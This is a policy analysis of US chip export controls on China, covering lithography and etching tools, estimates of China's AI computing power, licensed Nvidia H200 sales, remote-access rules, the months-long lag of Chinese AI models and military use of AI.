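The United States and its allies restricted strategic exports to communist countries from 1949 to 1994 through a committee called CoCom. This was the longest attempt to deny a rival technology. The Soviet Union copied American computers and chips and obtained some Western machines illegally, but it never caught up. It might have failed even without the controls, because Soviet chipmakers had no large consumer market and little competition, whereas Chinese chipmakers supply the world's largest electronics industry.

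Japan caught up in lithography without facing such controls. The American company GCA began selling steppers, machines that expose a wafer one field at a time, in 1978. Nikon followed in 1980 and had overtaken GCA by the middle of the decade. ASML overtook Nikon in the 2000s, largely because it moved faster on immersion and later on EUV. In the late 1990s the US government had kept Nikon and Canon out of an American EUV research programme but let ASML in. That exclusion probably hurt the Japanese companies, though it doesn't explain why they fell behind in immersion.

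Even rich companies with full access to technology can choose the wrong machine. According to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, IBM and Bell Labs invested heavily in X-ray lithography in the 1980s because engineers thought optical machines were near their limit.

South Korea and Taiwan caught up by buying the best foreign tools. Samsung began making DRAM in 1983 with a design licensed from Micron and led the world market about ten years later. TSMC, which Philips helped to found in 1987, took about three decades to pass Intel. So catching up can take decades even with free access to tools. Both still import most of their advanced machines, which supports one part of the protected-market argument, that chipmakers able to buy the best tools have little reason to help a domestic toolmaker improve.

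The United States put Fujian Jinhua (JHICC), a new Chinese DRAM maker, on the Entity List on 30 October 2018 and charged it two days later with stealing secrets from Micron. American toolmakers withdrew their engineers, and Jinhua stopped production within months. An American judge acquitted it in 2024. The listing set the company back by years, but by January 2026 it was making small quantities of HBM2E.

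YMTC recovered much faster after its listing in December 2022. It cut jobs and had to find new toolmakers, but it already had a competitive product and engineers who knew how to make it. Chinese toolmakers also had far more to offer in 2022 than in 2018, especially in the etching and deposition that flash memory needs. Listing seems to damage a company most when it doesn't yet have a working process.

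Shortages have also encouraged new industries outside China. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that French firms took up mechanised cotton spinning when a blockade during the Napoleonic Wars cut off British competition. When China reduced its rare-earth exports in 2010, companies elsewhere developed new technology and other sources of supply.

### Why etching differs from lithography

A control can reduce output immediately and still raise domestic investment for years. Suppose it first cuts output by a share d, and the extra investment then makes output grow faster by h a year than it would have without the control. Output returns to the level it would otherwise have reached after t years, where

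t = −ln(1 − d) / h

With an initial loss of 10% and extra growth of 10% a year, recovery takes about one year. With a loss of 80% and the same extra growth, it takes 16 years, and making up for the chips the country didn't produce takes even longer. The numbers are invented, but etching is closer to the first case and lithography to the second.

A fab that can't buy an American etching machine can try one from AMEC or Naura. It may lose some yield at first, but its engineers can help the toolmaker fix the problems. The US government had seen the results of this by 2015, when it lifted an older control on one kind of etching machine after finding that comparable machines were available in China. China's share of dry-etching sales has since reached 11%, while its share of lithography sales remains close to zero.

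Chinese fabs that can't buy EUV machines have no domestic substitute. They can use multi-patterning, which lowers their output of good chips, but more money will not quickly produce the missing mirrors and light source. Foreign companies have therefore lost sales from the EUV ban, but it has not created a Chinese competitor so far. Restricting older DUV machines involves a harder trade-off because China may soon make its own. Selling ASML's versions helps SMIC make more chips now, while blocking them would give Aishengna more customers.

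The two kinds of tool also depend on each other. Multi-patterning needs more etching and deposition per wafer, so the ban on EUV sales has probably increased demand for Chinese tools. But SMIC can test those tools on real wafers only because it still has ASML's DUV machines. A complete ban on lithography machines could therefore hurt Naura and AMEC, at least until Chinese lithography machines were ready.

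CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes how the controls reduce China's access to advanced technology in the short term but also strengthen its push for self-sufficiency. Much of the disagreement is about which years matter. Someone who expects the next five years of AI to be decisive could call the controls a success even if China has good EUV machines by 2040. The same outcome would be a failure for an American toolmaker that permanently loses the Chinese market.

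### What would count as evidence

Nobody can observe how China would have developed without export controls, and its drive for self-reliance predates them. China launched its national chip fund in 2014 and "Made in China 2025" a year later. The fund's second phase, in 2019, was almost 50% larger than the first, and the third, in 2024, was more than two thirds larger than the second. The latest increase may mean that the 2022 controls sped up investment, but the fund was already growing, and American action against Huawei had begun before the second phase.

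The clearest sign that controls slow China would be a growing gap in manufacturing, and there is some evidence of one. SMIC began 14 nm production in late 2019, about four years after TSMC reached a similar process. It was about five years behind at 7 nm, and its planned N+4 process would match the density of TSMC's N5 about eight years later. However, each generation is harder to make than the last. The American foundry GlobalFoundries abandoned its 7 nm process in 2018 even though it could buy any machine it wanted, so some of SMIC's delay might have happened without controls.

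Technical difficulty seems to explain the differences in China's progress between tools better than export controls do. If controls speed China up, Chinese toolmakers should gain most where foreign tools became hard to buy, and soon after the rules changed. Polishing tools fit this pattern, since China's share jumped in 2023. But CSET found the largest gain in testers for simple chips, which the controls hardly affect, and no gain in atomic layer deposition, where China needs domestic tools much more.

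One way to test whether protection has produced competitive Chinese tools would be to relax an export control and see whether Chinese fabs went back to foreign suppliers. The result would be hard to interpret because Beijing presses fabs to buy domestic equipment, so they might keep buying Chinese machines even if they considered them worse.

The MATCH Act could provide a test in lithography if it stops sales of the NXT:1980i. Aishengna would probably get more orders, which would support the protected-market argument, but SMIC and CXMT might also have to expand more slowly. Analysts would need to know how far China's output of advanced wafers fell below its earlier trend, and how many years it took to recover, to judge the overall effect.

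## What AI developers achieve with the hardware they have

Chinese AI developers have about three times as much computing power as Chinese-designed chips alone could give them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts the chips by source and puts the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Range |
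|---|---|---|
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD publish their accounts. It includes about 1.5 million H20s, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the American rules of October 2023. These count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because the H20 is slow at arithmetic. But an H20 reads its memory at 4 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35 for an H100. Measured by memory speed, China's H20s are equivalent to almost 1.8 million H100s, so it is better equipped to run models than the table suggests.

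Estimates of how many chips China smuggles and rents are largely guesswork. ChinaTalk's simulation of chip smuggling in 2025 gave a median of 240,000, which rose to 312,000 after news of one alleged scheme to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. The estimate for rented chips depends mostly on a few large sites in Southeast Asia, especially a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia. King (2026) estimates in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that rented American chips could already be adding over 60% to China's computing power, while ChinaTalk's figures imply 56%.

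ChinaTalk's companion article *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* estimates the total from the computing that Chinese models need. It finds a minimum of 558,000 H100-equivalents, assumes that this is only 20% of what China has, and also arrives at 2.8 million. This agreement is weak confirmation because the total would be 1.9 million if the share were 30% and 5.6 million if it were 10%. An official Chinese figure is a better check. According to a speech that one of ChinaTalk's readers found on the National Data Administration's website, China had 1,590,000 petaflops of AI computing power at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, as such Chinese figures usually do, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, compared with ChinaTalk's total of 1.8 million for chips inside China.

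The United States has several times as much AI computing power as China. ChinaTalk cites an Epoch AI estimate of 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, and Patel and colleagues put the American share of deployed computing power above 70% in September 2025. Together, these figures imply about 14 million H100-equivalents in the United States, five times China's total and nearly eight times the amount located inside China. CSIS projected a ratio of only about three to one at the end of 2025, with 14.3 million AI chips in the United States and 4.6 million in China, but its count doesn't adjust for performance, so an H20 counts the same as a Blackwell.

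These ratios are much smaller than the gap in production (Nvidia makes about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei) because China built up its stock over several years and got much of it from Nvidia. Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 imply that chipmakers will add about 44 million H100-equivalents to the world's stock, with about 1.1 million coming from Chinese designers. If the 20 million was roughly the stock at the start of the year, China's share would fall from 9% to under 5% by the end of it, not counting new imports and rented chips.

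### The licensed chips in Hong Kong

Imports could slow that decline. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 and has more and faster memory. Under the arrangement, TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and they go to China through the United States, which charges a 25% tariff.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed in November that companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips and the Commerce Department had approved more than 879,000. The approvals took six months, according to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). If all the approved chips were as powerful as the H200, they would match Huawei's entire output for 2026.

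Few Nvidia H200 chips have reached Chinese data centres. In July, Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a very small quantity had arrived in mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent then received about 10,000 H200s each, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

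The Chinese government is now the main obstacle to importing H200s. Two people told Reuters in early November that about 600,000 of the chips were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The Information had reported in July that Beijing might admit fewer than 200,000, for training models, and wanted companies to run their models on Chinese chips where possible. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that most licensed chips must stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them. At 700 watts each, 600,000 H200s would draw 420 megawatts, not counting cooling or the rest of the servers.

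On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of them in the quarter to 25 October.

That figure is hard to reconcile with the stockpile. At $25,000 each, 600,000 H200s would cost $15 billion, over six times the quarter's sales, and Kessler had found hardly any in Hong Kong in July. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the chips as sold, or Reuters' sources gave too high a number.

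Prices in China reflect developers' strong demand for the H200. By the end of October, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $890,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card, the RTX Pro 5500, which complies with the export rules. Beijing's limits on the H200 therefore do real harm to Chinese AI companies, which suggests that the government cares a great deal about giving Huawei and its competitors a market.

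### The new limit on rented chips

The US has also moved to restrict the renting of computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the November rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using data centres in other countries to get around the export controls.

A data centre needs a licence for new American chips if it provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Sites that share work over a network count as one. Chinese companies would have to spread the million or so rented H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's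 estimate over more than 1,300 unconnected data centres to keep each one below the limit.

Operators already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for a cloud company that wants to keep buying Nvidia chips, but weak for an operator that already has the chips it needs. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers. If the rule stopped all renting, China would lose over a third of its computing power.

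Chinese companies seem able to use rented chips abroad for large training runs. Bresnick reports that ByteDance and Alibaba train language models abroad. ChinaTalk doubts that large runs are feasible because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but during training, chips mostly exchange data with each other inside the data centre, so it hardly matters where the engineers are. China's restrictions on exporting user data are probably a bigger obstacle.

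### How far Chinese models are behind

The best Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones in late 2026, although they led among models that anyone can download. Epoch AI measured the lag by taking a Chinese model's score on an index that combines many tests and finding when an American model first reached it. In early 2026 it put the average lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range from four to 14. DeepSeek's R1, for example, came out in January 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed o1, the first prominent model trained to reason at length before answering.

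Comparing scores on the same date can understate the gap between American and Chinese models. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, according to Stanford University's *AI Index*. But users asking everyday questions may not notice a difference that matters a lot in long programming tasks or research.

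Both measures probably overstate Chinese developers' abilities a little. They cover only released models, and the leading American companies have stronger models they haven't released. A developer can also prepare a model for well-known tests. Even so, the gap narrowed a good deal in 2024, and Chinese companies have stayed close since, despite having far fewer chips.

### Training on Chinese chips

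Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* examined 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that over 90% were trained on Western chips. DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s.

Running a finished model on Chinese chips is easier than training one. A small group of chips can serve each user separately, and if one group fails, another can take over. In training, thousands of chips work on the same calculation and constantly exchange results, so one faulty chip or slow connection can hold up all the others. Developers must also adapt software they wrote for Nvidia chips.

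The Financial Times reported that in 2025 DeepSeek tried to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips, at the government's urging, but could not complete a successful run even with Huawei engineers on site. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for running the model.

Others have had more success. Huawei's researchers reported in 2025 that they had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), on about 6,000 Ascend chips. They got 30% of the chips' theoretical speed, a respectable figure for a model of that kind. Bresnick reports that the start-up Zhipu has also released a model trained on Chinese chips. This is more encouraging for the industry, because Huawei knows its hardware better than any customer could. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* also describes Chinese chips as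 serving popular models and beginning to power training runs.

Chinese chips can train a large model, but it is much less certain that they can train one as good as the best American models, because that takes many failed experiments as well as one successful run. Beijing's guidance to use H200s for training and Chinese chips for running models suggests that officials see the same weakness.

Chinese developers have been open about the shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal of its own to research. He saw at most a 20% chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years.

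### Why a large gap in chips becomes a lag of months

AI improves so quickly that even a large disadvantage in computing power corresponds to a fairly short time. Suppose the leading country has R times as much computing power for training as its rival. If its training runs grow by a factor g each year, and better methods make the same computing power a times as useful each year, the rival is behind by

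t = ln R / ln(g × a)

years, provided it knows the same methods. If training runs grow fourfold a year and methods improve threefold, a ratio of 25 gives a lag of 16 months, and a ratio of five gives eight months. Each doubling of the ratio adds only about three months.

The second result is close to Epoch AI's average, but the match is partly luck, since the growth rates are rough and no company trains a model with all of its country's chips. The formula is more useful for showing why the lag is much less dramatic than the gap in chip production. The relevant ratio is about five, not 25, because it covers all the chips that developers can use, including imported and rented ones.

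The formula also assumes that Chinese developers know the best methods, and they often do. American researchers published many of the basic techniques, and Chinese companies have added their own. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each piece of text. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million chip-hours for V3's training, while Meta used about 31 million for the largest version of Llama 3.1, an earlier model of roughly similar quality. DeepSeek's figure leaves out its earlier experiments, but the saving is still large.

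Developers can also train their own models on the answers of a rival's model, a technique called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Distillation is much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. But a company that depends on it has to wait for someone else's model, so distillation is more useful for staying a few months behind than for taking the lead.

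If Chinese developers learned of every new method six months late, their lag would grow by less than three months, according to the formula. Secrecy alone would therefore not have given American companies a long lead at the recent pace of progress.

### Whether China needs many chips or one large cluster

CSIS argues against comparing China's total number of chips with that of the United States, because China only needs enough in one place for at least one company to train a leading model. It thinks China could already match xAI's cluster of about 100,000 chips in Memphis and perhaps later clusters of 300,000 to 500,000. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* similarly describes a concentration of the most important chips as more worrying than a large number of weak ones.

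On paper, the 160,000 Ascend 950DTs that DeepSeek plans to put in one data centre equal about 82,000 H100s, which would have been among the world's largest clusters in 2024. American companies have since moved to larger clusters. *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* calculates that a single system using all of Huawei's parts for 1.1 million Ascend 910Cs would match OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, with the equivalent of about 350,000 Blackwell chips. That is more than ten times the computing power of DeepSeek's planned cluster. Huawei is much more likely to sell its chips to many customers, as it has done already.

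China could in principle order its companies to pool their chips. Since 2022 the government has tried to link data centres into a national computing network, but taking chips from ByteDance or Alibaba would hurt companies that earn money with them and employ many of the country's best AI engineers. Chips from different generations and makers are also hard to combine in a single training run.

The stronger objection is that developers also need chips to run their models. In ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate, a dedicated training cluster accounts for 128,000 of the 558,000 H100-equivalents that China needs at minimum. Most of the rest goes to running models for users. A company that used all its chips for training would have a good model but no chips to serve it to users, and it would lose the revenue that pays for the next model. Chinese developers partly avoid this problem by releasing their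 models for others to run, which spreads the models widely but earns the developers little.

CSIS itself expects concentration to stop working as training runs grow. It cites forecasts that one leading model could require millions of chips by 2030, when a mix of smuggled, imported and domestic chips would no longer be enough. The argument is therefore strongest for the next year or two and weakens after that, unless training needs grow more slowly than CSIS expects.

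### Military use

Military AI needs far fewer chips than a commercial AI service, and some of it runs well on older chips. Bresnick draws on a CSET study of thousands of public procurement documents from the Chinese armed forces. The documents include requests for drone swarms, robotic dogs, underwater vehicles, deepfake systems, and software that advises commanders or predicts an opponent's moves. Many of the requests have small budgets and short deadlines, which suggests that the armed forces are trying out many ideas.

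Recognising a ship or vehicle in a camera image does not necessarily require an advanced chip, but Bresnick thinks that combining data from many sensors, supporting commanders' decisions, and training or running large language models do. Even these tasks can require few chips. A single server with eight H200s has enough memory to run a model the size of DeepSeek's V3, so a handful of smuggled servers could be enough for a headquarters. National chip output is therefore a poor guide to what the armed forces can do with existing AI.

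The documents show that the Chinese military has sought American chips, including ones under export controls. Bresnick finds no sign that American companies supply them directly and thinks distributors probably do. DeepSeek's models also appear repeatedly in the documents. The military's use of commercial models may matter more than its efforts to obtain chips, because an American chip used to train such a model can help the military even if the military never has the chip. The Commerce Department's approvals for Alibaba and Tencent are controversial for the same reason, since the Pentagon lists both as Chinese military companies.

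Procurement requests show what officers want, but not which systems work or which units have received them, and public requests leave out secret projects. Better chips would help the Chinese military most where it relies on the newest language models. Bresnick therefore describes export controls as a way to gain time and doesn't expect them to stop Chinese military AI in every area.

### What could lengthen or shorten the lead

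A chip shortage is now slowing American companies too. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that renting an H100 cost more in 2026 than several years earlier, even though much better chips had since come out. TSMC's chief executive said in November 2025 that demand for its advanced processes was about three times what it could supply, and he did not expect supply to catch up before 2027. Memory is also scarce. Memory makers cut investment in 2023 and 2024 after losing money, and SK Hynix's chief executive has said the shortage could last until 2030.

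CNAS concludes that every chip sold to China is one fewer for the United States and its allies. In March 2026, when sales of the H200 stalled, Nvidia moved some of its TSMC capacity to its next generation, Vera Rubin, which American companies had ordered. The trade-off isn't quite one for one, because the H200's processor uses an older TSMC process than Rubin's, so the two compete more directly for memory and packaging than for wafers. But the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong contain a great deal of high-bandwidth memory that currently helps neither China nor the United States.

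The shortage alone is unlikely to close the gap, since Chinese companies face a worse shortage. If training runs only doubled each year instead of quadrupling, a fivefold advantage would be worth 11 months instead of eight, because fivefold growth would take longer. But the advantage would shrink if Chinese production grew faster than American purchases. A hardware lead lasts as long as the leader's chip supply grows at least as fast as its rival's in percentage terms, and fades if a lack of factories, electricity or money stops that growth in the leading country first.

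The lead would also fade if extra computing power stopped making models much better. Chinese developers could then catch up with the chips they have, and the two countries would differ mainly in how many users they could serve. There is little sign of this so far, with American developers buying every chip they can get.

AI that helps with AI research could make hardware more important. A company with more chips can run more AI researchers, and those researchers need chips for their experiments, so an early advantage could compound. Suppose methods improved thirtyfold a year instead of threefold. Under the formula, a fivefold advantage would then give a lead of only four months, but those months would bring as much progress as eight do now. If the rival also learned of each method six months late, the lead would grow by another four months, more than the same delay adds today.

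Leading companies would then have much more reason to keep their methods secret, and rivals more reason to steal them. A stolen model would also be more valuable than it is now, because a country could use it for its own research, though its chips would limit the scale.
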